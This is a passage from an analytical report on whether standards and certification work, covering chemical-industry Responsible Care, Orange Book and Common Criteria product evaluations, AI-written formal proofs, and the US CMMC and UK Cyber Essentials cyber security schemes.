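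Later data also cast doubt on the reason they give for the instrument. In a 2017 appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found that firms with a high share of hazardous air pollutants were less likely to be members. They had expected this because they thought firms already paying for compulsory controls would not want further costs. An instrument can work whether it makes membership more or less likely, and firms' motives may have changed over time, but the original explanation is less convincing if the opposite one fits later years.

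The estimate is also imprecise. It is significant only at the 10% level, so a result at least this large would occur 5% to 10% of the time if membership had no effect. The average effect across all plants in the study is about 1.8 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 4 fewer to 0.4 more. The estimated reduction in fatal accidents was smaller and not significant.

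Another of the study's results shows that its estimate of the size of the effect is unreliable. In a separate analysis of accidents that involved process safety or violations related to the programme's codes, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that member plants would have had 6.70 such accidents per 100 plants each year without the programme. Their estimate for all accidents is only 4.31, although that total should include every accident in the narrower category.

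They also tried matching, which pairs member plants with similar plants outside the programme, and found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants instead of 2.99. Given the members' actual rate of 1.59, that is a fall of about 30%. Matching can't account for unobserved differences, so it would understate the benefit if members were more dangerous in ways missing from the data. But it doesn't imply that members would otherwise have had nearly four times as many accidents as other plants. If the programme did reduce accidents, 30% is more plausible than 69%.

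### Who pays for accidents and pollution

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the different results to how much a company gained from each kind of improvement. An accident can destroy equipment and raise the firm's insurance and liability costs. Managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention to safety, and workers have an obvious interest in cooperating. Cutting pollution, however, often requires expensive new equipment. Many of the toxic chemicals on the federal register were unregulated, so a firm that reduced them might gain nothing, and most of the benefit would go to people living nearby.

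Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that companies needed a programme to do something already in their interest because senior managers often neglect safety even when neglect is expensive. An annual report that the chief executive has to sign, together with questions from other executives, may correct this. On that view, a standard with weak checks can work when its main purpose is to remind firms of their own interests.

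Tanker owners similarly fitted crude oil washing, which saved them oil, even where the treaty did not require it. But the evidence from the chemical industry supports the explanation only weakly. The accident result is half of the contrast, and it may be partly or wholly due to chance or a faulty instrument. In a 2014 paper, Li and colleagues applied a similar method to 1995–2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that other companies had caught up.

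Even if both results are right, they do not show that who bears the harm explains the difference between them. Accidents were also cheaper to prevent, because better management could reduce them considerably without new equipment. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare pollutants that are equally expensive to cut but whose release costs the firm different amounts. The pollution studies do not allow this comparison because they add all the chemicals together.

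The accident data also count only deaths and injuries among workers, although the programme was supposed to prevent disasters like Bhopal, which also killed people living around the plant. A company's losses from such a disaster may be far smaller than the public's, particularly if the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. This gives companies a reason to set up a programme together, but each company has a reason to let the others do the work.

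### What certification added

The American Chemistry Council approved compulsory third-party certification in June 2002, after years of criticism. The requirement took effect in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to obtain their first certificate and then had to renew it every three years. Andrew King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

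Because members needed certificates and other chemical companies did not, researchers could compare how the two groups changed after 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna made this comparison in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), using emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on average. An unpublished 2013 version of their work had found that certification reduced emissions, so this result too has changed with the analysis. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied accidents over the same years, covering 1,136 plants and 566 firms, and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

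The accident result is limited evidence because serious accidents are rare. The 2014 version of the study, which covered more plants, contained only 55 accidents at member plants in sixteen years. Member plants had about 3.2 accidents a year in the decade before certification became compulsory and 3.8 a year afterwards, while the number at other plants barely changed. Those counts show no sign of a benefit, but the 95% confidence interval in that version runs from about 0.4 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year to 0.6 more. Member plants averaged only 0.81, so certification could have halved their accidents without the study detecting it.

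If certification did change little, the programme's content may be the reason. An auditor can confirm that a company has a pollution target, a responsible manager and a schedule of reviews. But a company that chose an easy target can pass the audit and go on polluting as before, so even full compliance can have almost no effect. Certification makes it harder for companies to claim procedures they do not have, but it does not add a pollution limit that the standard lacks. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, also leaves organisations to set many of their own objectives.

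Timing may also have hidden some of the effect, because members knew by mid-2002 that auditors were coming. Some probably improved their systems before 2005, which would make the later change look smaller. Li and colleagues propose that certification put no further pressure on firms to prevent accidents because safety measures were already in every firm's interest. This is consistent with Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation, but it cannot account for the result on emissions. Firms had less reason to reduce emissions on their own, so outside pressure could add more.

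### Certified safety systems in other industries

Certification looks more useful in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* by Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024). They studied OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workers' health and safety, since replaced by ISO 45001. To be certified, a workplace must have certain processes but does not have to reach any particular injury rate, as LRQA, a certification company, acknowledges in its podcast *The Future in Focus*. Viswanathan and colleagues combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They examined roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, another certifier.

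Certified workplaces had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones even before certification. To separate this selection effect from the effect of the standard, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how the two groups changed over time. They estimate that certification itself reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that required a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

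The method accounts for stable differences between the groups but not for changes that began at the same time as certification. For instance, a company that appoints a more safety-minded manager may both seek a certificate and replace its dangerous machines, and the new machines might have reduced injuries without the certificate. Responsible Care's requirement is less prone to this problem because it applied to every member at once, regardless of each company's plans.

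There are also good reasons to expect the studies' results to differ. Viswanathan and colleagues measured the effect of obtaining certification, which for many workplaces probably meant building or overhauling a safety system. The Responsible Care studies measured what happened when auditors began checking systems that members were already supposed to have. Injuries are much more common than accidents that kill someone or put three people in hospital, so a 20% change in injuries is easier to detect. And firms pay for many of their workers' injuries through lost time and compensation, which gives them a reason to make a safety system work.

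Studies elsewhere have produced mixed results. Joo and Baek (2023), in *The consequences of ISO 45001*, matched certified and uncertified workplaces in South Korea and found no significant difference in injuries or deaths. They used a survey from a single year, so they could not tell whether certified workplaces had improved. In Ontario, *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* reports some evidence of fewer injuries, but only for certain kinds of firm and certain groups of entrants. That programme pays firms as they make progress, even if they do not finish.

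Safer workplaces were more likely to obtain OHSAS 18001 certification, so a buyer looking for a safe supplier can rely on the certificate even if certification itself did not improve safety. A government that wants fewer injuries benefits only from the reduction that certification causes. In Responsible Care, dirtier firms were more likely to join, so a customer who chose suppliers for their membership during the 1990s would, on average, have ended up with dirtier ones.

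## Security evaluation of computer products, from the Orange Book to Common Criteria

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published a fixed scale of security requirements for computers, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover, and revised it in 1985. Government evaluators decided which products met the requirements, whereas the chemical industry's codes let companies assess themselves and choose their own targets.

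The problem dated from the late 1960s, when people began to share computers. The armed forces wanted to keep classified files on machines that some users without clearance also used. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Department of Defense first paid contractors to build secure systems, then decided in the late 1970s to set criteria for products that companies already sold. Lipner reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later ran Microsoft's programme for developing secure software.

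### What the classes required

The Orange Book had seven classes. Lipner's figures show how many evaluations vendors completed in each:

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that met no higher class | – |
| C1 | Users can control access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also records what each user does and clears old data from reused storage | 32 |
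| B1 | The system enforces security labels that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A more carefully structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse completely | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proofs about the design | 4 |

The largest change in features came at B1. In the C classes, a file's owner decides who else may read it. From B1 upwards, the system gives the file a label, such as "Secret", and stops even its owner from passing it to someone without clearance. It also stops programs from copying Secret data into an unclassified file, in case they contain hidden malicious code.

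A1 required the same features as B3 but much stronger evidence that they worked. The developer had to write a formal specification, which describes the design in mathematical language, and prove that the design obeyed the security policy. The developer needed only an informal argument that the program code matched the specification. Drafts of the book included a higher class, A2, with proofs about the source code, but the final version treated this as a possibility for the future.

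### Why so few products reached the top

The officials in charge expected vendors to pass at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then move on to the higher classes. They called B1 "training wheels". But by 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Honeywell's Multics and SCOMP, had passed at B2 or above. Over the whole period, 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or higher, and some of those were repeat evaluations of the same product.

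Digital Equipment came close to producing another A1 system, the VAX security kernel, which would have let one computer run several operating systems while keeping their secret data separate. The company cancelled the evaluation in 1990 because it thought the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

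Lipner attributes the failure mainly to weak demand. The government bought too few computers to change how vendors designed them, and commercial customers had no use for mandatory labels. Even military users struggled with them. In an experiment at the Naval Research Laboratory, an email system that followed the rules was almost unusable. Designers could exempt certain programs from the rules, but every exemption weakened the mathematical argument that the system was secure. Schaefer adds in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were meant for standalone computers, while customers were by then connecting their machines to networks. The top classes therefore failed partly because they required features that few people wanted, and a demanding standard for more useful features might have been adopted more widely.

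Vendors also found it hard to predict whether a product would pass. An early draft had named example systems for each class, including IBM's RACF security software as a candidate for C2, but officials removed the examples. Evaluators put RACF in C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not clear old data from reused storage. The text at least made that requirement clear, unlike some others. C2 required access controls on "named objects", and evaluators and vendors disagreed about whether this included the channels that programs use to exchange messages. A 1988 entry in an online forum for settling such questions defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

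Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little documentation for those classes. Vendors hired people to write documents that their developers did not use. The Orange Book was stricter and more detailed than Responsible Care, but many of its requirements were still not verifiable criteria because competent people interpreted them differently.

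Adoption grew after the government lowered its ambitions. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Vendors completed an average of 3 evaluations a year from 1984 to 1991 and more than 7 a year from 1992 to 1998. Soon almost every commercial operating system available to government customers had gone through a C2 evaluation. Because the policy made a low class compulsory, the increase could be due to the lower demands, the compulsion or both.

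C2's features, such as user-controlled file access and activity logs, are now common. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. If so, the widespread adoption of C2 achieved little. But the few A1 systems could have mattered out of proportion to their number if they held the most valuable secrets.

### What a Common Criteria certificate says

Only American vendors could use the Orange Book scheme, so European countries created their own. Companies that sold in both the United States and Europe had to pay for two evaluations. At the end of the 1990s, an international standard called the Common Criteria replaced the American and European schemes. By 2015, 17 countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

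Under the Common Criteria, the maker chooses what to claim and writes a security target, which defines the product, its security features and the conditions in which customers will use it. An independent laboratory then checks the claims, and an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7 indicates how thoroughly. The highest levels require formal methods but, like the Orange Book's A1 class, apply them to the specification rather than the finished code. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar et al., 2023) reports that certification takes months or even years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The maker pays the laboratory, which creates the usual risk that the laboratory will be lenient.

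A maker can also base its claims on a protection profile, a ready-made list of requirements for one type of product. Profiles let customers compare products, but they were optional. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004) says they had not caught on as their designers expected, partly because writing one took so much work.

In October 2002, more than two and a half years after Windows 2000 went on sale, Microsoft announced that the system had passed its Common Criteria evaluation at level 4 (Redmond Channel Partner, *Windows and Common Criteria*, 2003). According to Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*, the certificate covered three editions of the system, each with Service Pack 3 and one particular hotfix, so a customer who installed a later security update was no longer running the certified configuration.

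The claims came from the Controlled Access Protection Profile, a successor to class C2. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, quotes the profile's assumption of a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. The profile covers accidental or casual attempts to break security and explicitly excludes determined, well-funded attackers. The certificate therefore gave some assurance that Windows 2000 could keep ordinary colleagues out of one another's files, but almost none that it could protect a computer on the internet.

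Shapiro compares a certificate without its profile to proof that a program reliably paints the screen red, which doesn't help a customer who needs it black. A higher level would only make the customer more certain that the screen will be red. Shapiro also likens a level 4 evaluation to an audit that checks whether the paperwork exists but not the numbers in it. This is probably an exaggeration, because the assurance requirements also include independent testing and a vulnerability assessment, and Shapiro was developing a rival operating system. But the assumption about friendly users is in the profile itself, so the main criticism holds even if the evaluators did their work perfectly.

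Demand for the higher levels was again weak. Shapiro wrote in *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002) that the National Security Agency (NSA) had not published guidelines for higher-level evaluations because nobody was asking for them.

### The move to narrower tests

The NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up the American programme in 1997. It used accredited private laboratories to evaluate products for national security systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed it in *Information Assurance* (2006). According to Route Fifty's news report *GAO* (2006), the auditors criticised the programme for having no metrics or other evidence that evaluation made products more secure. Evaluations also took so long that agencies often could not find the products they needed on the approved list. LinuxSecurity's *GAO security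 accreditation program a tough sell* reports that the list sometimes had only older versions.

An agency with such a list could buy the certified old version, which might lack recent security fixes, or wait for the new one. So evaluation could make the agency less secure even if every laboratory did careful work. Shapiro was milder about the scheme in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), where he called evaluation beneficial but not worth its cost.

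Some national authorities had begun to doubt the process by 2005. They eventually concluded that detailed examinations of design documents brought no benefit, and turned to protection profiles with narrow requirements and specific tests. A profile for network equipment, for instance, might require the device to refuse outdated encryption and the laboratory to check this by attempting a connection with each outdated method. In early 2014 the American authority said that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and limited them to tests of specific features.

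That year the participating countries also changed their agreement to recognise one another's certificates. The old agreement covered certificates up to level 4. The new one covers evaluations against profiles that several countries have developed together, and otherwise only the first two levels. A maker could still pay for a deeper evaluation, but other countries no longer had to recognise the extra work.

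This reform made the requirements easier to check. Two laboratories that follow the same instructions should reach the same answer, and customers can compare products that have passed the same tests. The reform also limits the maker's freedom to exclude awkward parts of a product from the evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could never connect a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably did not test the camera's network connection, which is where many attackers would start.

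In exchange, governments mostly gave up searching for problems that nobody had listed in advance. A device can refuse every outdated encryption method and still contain a programming error that lets an attacker take control of it. Lipner's account suggests that this loss was small, because the older evaluations did not reliably find such errors either. Outsiders still cannot repeat much of the evaluation work. As of 2023, laboratories often kept their methods, tools and results confidential.

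### Vulnerabilities in certified products

Lipner writes that when outside researchers began hunting for flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. This is a broad judgement, not the result of a controlled comparison. Janovsky and colleagues later gathered more systematic evidence in the sec-certs project at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. They collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and wrote software to match the product names with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. When they checked a sample by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

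They found known vulnerabilities for 362 of the certificates, about 7%. The true share is probably higher, because only 13% of the certificates matched any product in the database. Of these vulnerabilities, 59% became public after certification. The most common causes, such as programs that write past the end of their allotted memory, resembled those in open-source software. Certification had evidently not removed these ordinary programming errors, but this does not show whether certified products had fewer of them.

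The study also tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. It used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two rankings are unrelated. The correlation between assurance level and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between level and average severity was −0.28, so products with higher levels tended to have less severe flaws. The level would account for only about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings, though Janovsky and colleagues call correlations of this size strong.

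Even this modest relationship may be a selection effect. Makers choose which level to seek, and a simple device is easier to evaluate thoroughly and may also have less that can go badly wrong. The severity comparison includes only products with a known vulnerability, and it leaves out smartcards, a major group of certified products, because their manufacturers rarely report flaws to the database. Most importantly, the study had no comparison group of uncertified products, so it cannot measure the effect of certification. It provides some evidence that more thoroughly evaluated products have less severe flaws, but almost none that they have fewer flaws.

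Certificates can also help identify affected products after a flaw is discovered. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in Infineon's security chips that let attackers work out secret encryption keys. Certificates for smartcards often name the certified chip inside. Using these references, the sec-certs software linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 others that referred to them. Such a search could have helped Estonia, whose national identity cards used an affected chip. A June 2017 warning to European Union members named other products, and the Estonian government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before an election with online voting. The automatic search alone would not have found the Estonian card, but an expert who knew which software library was at fault could have used it to find the card.

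### The falling cost of proof

The Orange Book favored mathematical proof but put proofs about code beyond its highest class because few developers could have produced them. Such proofs remained very laborious for decades. In 2009 a research team finished proving that the code of seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's other software), matched its specification. The work took about 20 person-years. Few companies could put that much work into a product they changed every year.

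AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a verification company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

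The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs to find crashes. A fuzz test can cover only some of the possible inputs. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof, so users do not have to trust Claude's reasoning. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs in the library.

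These proofs cover less than the one for seL4. A library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer or reveal a password, and parts of it that the test program does not use may still crash. The proofs also assume a program that does one thing at a time, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a type of processor called RISC-V. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes as notably harder to model, though Leip's team has produced a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86. The 20 person-years and the few weeks were therefore spent on proofs of different scope, but the reduction in effort is still enormous.

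AI systems have also proved more demanding properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported proofs about the software library behind the messaging app Signal. One of the properties is that an attacker who steals a user's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The proofs contain about 6.5 million lines, which a reviewer can leave to the proof checker. The reviewer can then concentrate on the specifications and processor model that the proofs rest on, which total about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% as many.

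A proof like this is close to an ideal verifiable criterion for a standard-setter. Anyone can rerun the checker and get the same answer, whoever paid for the proof. The proof's validity depends on the specification, just as the value of the Windows 2000 certificate depended on its profile. If a specification assumes that all users are friendly, even a flawless proof won't cover hostile ones. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work is increasingly choosing the specification, model and assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, but the 26,000 lines behind the Signal proofs suggest they are right that people still need to check these choices.

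Cheaper proofs may also help with adoption. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* warns that people may not adopt verified software even when it exists, as happened with the Orange Book's top classes. Customers then had to switch to unfamiliar systems, and in 2002 Shapiro still thought no promising secure operating system would be compatible with existing software. The Signal proofs, by contrast, apply to the library's unmodified code, so its users can benefit without changing products or giving up features.

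## Cyber security rules for organisations: self-declared and inspected

A company can buy a certified firewall and leave the factory password on it. Product evaluation cannot prevent that, so some cyber security standards apply to the organisation that uses the equipment. Two of them, one American and one British, can be checked in more than one way, which helps to separate the effect of a rule's content from the effect of inspection.

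The American scheme covers defence contractors. The US Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which store controlled unclassified information. This information, such as technical data about weapons, is not secret, but the government restricts it. In 2015 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published security requirements for companies that hold it, in SP 800-171. There are now 110 requirements. Contractors had to comply by 31 December 2017, according to slides by the department's assessment centre, DIBCAC (2020).

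Some of the requirements are easy to check. Contractors must use multifactor authentication, for example, which requires a token or something similar as well as a password, and an inspector can test this by trying to log in. Other requirements leave the details open. When the department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, recommended passwords of at least 15 characters, the chief information officer's office replied that federal rules did not allow it to demand that much. Two inspectors could therefore disagree about whether a firm with ten-character passwords met the standard.

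### What auditors found behind the declarations

At first contractors declared their compliance simply by accepting a contract that required it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) describes in detail what some of them had done. The auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 whose contracts had expired, who held no controlled information, or who kept it only on government systems. They also revisited one firm from an earlier audit. In the end they examined the security controls of nine companies.

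All nine companies audited had deficiencies. Two did not use multifactor authentication to protect their networks, and the other seven had not set it up on every workstation. The audit's summary, however, lists only seven companies as failing on multifactor authentication. Eight had weak rules for locking accounts, seven allowed weak passwords and six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities. One company's system administrator said that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses. An official at another company thought it unnecessary because the building had good physical security.

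The department had no process for discovering any of this. Its contracting offices did not verify security before awarding contracts, and did not always know which contracts involved controlled information. Contractors reported 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, but that count is an unreliable measure of how many occurred, because a firm with poor monitoring may never notice a theft. One of the audited companies did not document or track its incidents.

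Nine companies are a small sample, and the auditors did not choose them at random. If they had, nine failures out of nine would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 72% of similar contractors had some deficiency. In a second review, in 2022, the Inspector General examined ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

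However, a long list of requirements makes perfect compliance unlikely. If a firm had an independent 98% chance of meeting each of the 110 requirements, it would meet all of them only 11% of the time. Ten fairly secure companies could therefore all fail, as the ten in the 2019 audit did. The details of that audit are more worrying than the number of companies that failed, because the failures included gaps in basic protections that attackers routinely look for.

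### Scores that nobody had to pass

Since late 2020 contractors have had to give the department a score. A firm that meets every requirement scores 110. It loses points for each one it misses, more for the important ones, and the lowest possible score is −203. According to Aerospace Corporation's *Supplier Performance Risk System* (2021), contracting officers had to verify that a bidder had an assessment on record, which could be a self-assessment. They did not have to check whether the score was good.

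Many firms seem to have admitted to poor security under this arrangement. MeriTalk reports average scores of −25 in 2022 and −12 in 2024 from an industry survey. Scores have since risen to record levels, but Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident in their score fell from 94% in 2024 to 65% in the latest survey. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissioned the research. Only 67% of respondents said they had submitted a score. Firms may have inflated their scores as outside assessments approached. They may also have learned more about the requirements and realised how uncertain their earlier answers had been.

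Court cases provide firmer evidence that some scores were badly wrong. The False Claims Act lets the US government recover money from anyone who makes false statements to obtain federal payments. A private whistleblower can bring the case and keep a share of the proceeds. DTC's *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* describes the case of MORSE Corp, which gave itself a score of 104. An outside audit found a score of −142, which is 246 points lower on a 313-point scale. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025, including $851,000 that went to a whistleblower inside the company. Penn State University paid $1.25 million over inflated scores on 15 defence and NASA contracts, after its former chief information officer came forward.

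These cases reached the authorities because something was wrong, so they are not a representative sample of contractors. They do show how large an error could remain in the official record until an insider reported it. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* also mentions an $875,000 settlement by Georgia Tech Research Corporation. According to the update, a false statement is enough to make a contractor liable, even if nobody breaks into its systems. This makes the law more useful for prevention than a penalty that applies only after a theft.

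How well a penalty deters false claims depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose a company can save $500,000 by claiming controls that it doesn't have. With a penalty like MORSE's, the saving exceeds the average penalty unless the chance of getting caught is above 11%. With a penalty like Georgia Tech's, the chance would have to exceed 57%. Legal fees and lost contracts would lower both thresholds, but a small firm may have only one or two employees who know enough about its security to report a false claim.

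### Adding an outside assessor

After the 2019 audit, the department began to build the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and Congress required a common security framework for contractors around the same time. The first version had five levels. Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the defence industry, objected to its complexity and especially to the cost of outside assessments. In November 2021 the department announced a simpler version with three levels and more self-assessment. The scheme then stayed largely on hold until late 2024 while officials completed the regulations, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*.

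The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), describes how the three levels were meant to work. The department's CIO's programme page gives the position since July 2026, when the department suspended the outside assessments:

| Level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Planned check | Check since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
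| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessment every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise self-assessment | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 110 plus 24 more | Government assessment every three years | Suspended |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessments. In Phase II, due a year later, many contractors would have needed a certificate from an accredited private assessor to win a contract. The assessor would read a company's policies and technical records, interview its employees and test some of its security measures.

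Level 2 comes close to a clean comparison of self-assessment and outside assessment, because both use the same 110 requirements. But the department suspended the outside assessments before they became widespread, and nobody has published a comparison of break-ins at certified and uncertified contractors. A comparison based on the early certificates wouldn't be fair, because firms that volunteered before the deadline were probably better prepared than the rest.

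The assessors need checking too. The firm pays its assessor, as makers of computer products do and as AI developers may do with their auditors. The accreditation body that the department appointed must decide which assessors are competent. The Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* recommended that this body verify whether the certified assessors listed by organisations it had already authorised worked for those organisations.

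### Too few assessors or too few candidates

In December 2025 the country had 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. ExecutiveGov estimates that about 80,000 contractors need Level 2. Assessing them all over three years would require nearly 27,000 assessments a year, or about 42 for each assessor, and more if assessors work in teams. GAO criticised the department for having no documented plan for a shortage. Officials said they could waive the requirement where necessary, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of verifying security.

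Yet assessors had spare capacity. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports 125 certifications in February 2026, against an estimated capacity of 1,496 a month, and attributes the gap to contractors not being ready. ISI sells help with preparation, so it has an interest in this explanation, and its capacity estimate may be too high. Even at that capacity, the first round of 80,000 assessments would take about four and a half years, which is longer than a certificate lasts.

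Certificates remained rare. In February, 896 companies had final certificates and 36 had conditional ones, according to figures from a public meeting reported in Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*. By June the total was about 1,600, according to PreVeil, a software vendor, or 2% of the 80,000. Most companies had no legal need for a certificate until November, so many may have been waiting. But if firms had actually met the 110 requirements since 2017, getting ready should have mostly meant collecting evidence.

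### The cost of inspection and the cost of security

The department estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000. Only about $31,000 would go to the assessor, and the rest would cover preparation, documents and staff time. The estimate leaves out the cost of the security measures themselves, because contractors were already supposed to have them. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, estimates that total costs can reach $594,000. The assessor's fee is about 5% of that total, and the whole assessment is about 17%.

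Most of the expense therefore comes from meeting a requirement that is almost nine years old. CSIS notes that some critics of the scheme confuse this expense with the cost of the assessment. Self-declaration looked cheap partly because it let firms postpone the spending, and inspections would have made them pay all at once. The assessment is still a serious burden for a small supplier. A firm seeking its first defence contract would have to pay for new systems and an assessment before knowing whether it would win any business, while an established contractor could spread the cost over existing work.

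Large contractors made this worse by demanding Level 2 from some suppliers that did not need it, because they were unsure which suppliers might later receive controlled information. The department could reduce costs without weakening any of the 110 requirements by marking information more consistently, so that fewer firms and computers fall within the rules.

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended Phase II. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames "prohibitive compliance costs" and cites SBA reports that the scheme was forcing innovative companies out of the defence industry, but does not say how many had left. Contracting officers had to remove outside assessments from current solicitations and contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). The 110 requirements stayed in force, and the department said it would enforce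 them through self-assessments and selected government inspections.

The department then asked contractors which of the 110 requirements meaningfully reduce risk and which mainly create paperwork. It had made all 110 compulsory more than eight years earlier, apparently without good evidence on this question.

Over half of the more than 1,100 responses supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Companies that found the scheme expensive had the strongest reason to write, so the responses are a poor guide to industry opinion. The complaints are more informative. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* summarises press reports on 997 of the responses. According to this summary, firms often cited software licences, specialised systems, documentation and confusion about which information needs protection, and some also cited assessors' fees.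 If the cost is mainly for software and systems, suspending outside assessments chiefly saves money for firms that would otherwise have had to fix their security.

Self-assessment may also become riskier for honest but careless firms. Ramish and Prince (2026) argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that without an outside assessor, the contractor's own statements will face more scrutiny under the False Claims Act.

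The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, raises a different objection, that certification assesses security at only one moment. The yearly affirmation is supposed to cover the time between assessments, but it is another self-declaration. Certification can also slow changes to the standard. NIST published a new version of the requirements in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the old one, and the bodies that train assessors told GAO that updating their materials could take up to a year.

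In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, opposes any loosening of the standard. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October the department's task force had outlined possible reforms, including clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards and a narrower restart of Phase II. The department had not approved any of them or set a new date.

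A narrower restart could make sense, with the department requiring outside assessments only from the firms that hold the most sensitive information. This could protect much of the information that matters with far fewer assessors, but the department would need to know which firms those are, and it did not know this in 2019.

### Cyber Essentials and the role of the buyer

Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, has a much shorter list of five controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on users' access, and protection against malicious software. At the basic level, an organisation answers a questionnaire and a certification body reviews the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's systems. Both levels require the same five controls, so a buyer who wants more assurance can ask for the test without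 asking the supplier to meet a stricter standard.

The controls probably work against ordinary attacks. *Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (Such and colleagues, 2019) examined known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet with ready-made tools, and found that the controls would fully or partly block most of them. This supports the choice of controls, but the study estimates only what they can do when a firm applies them properly. It does not measure how many certified firms do so, or how well the controls work against a skilled attacker who has chosen a particular target.

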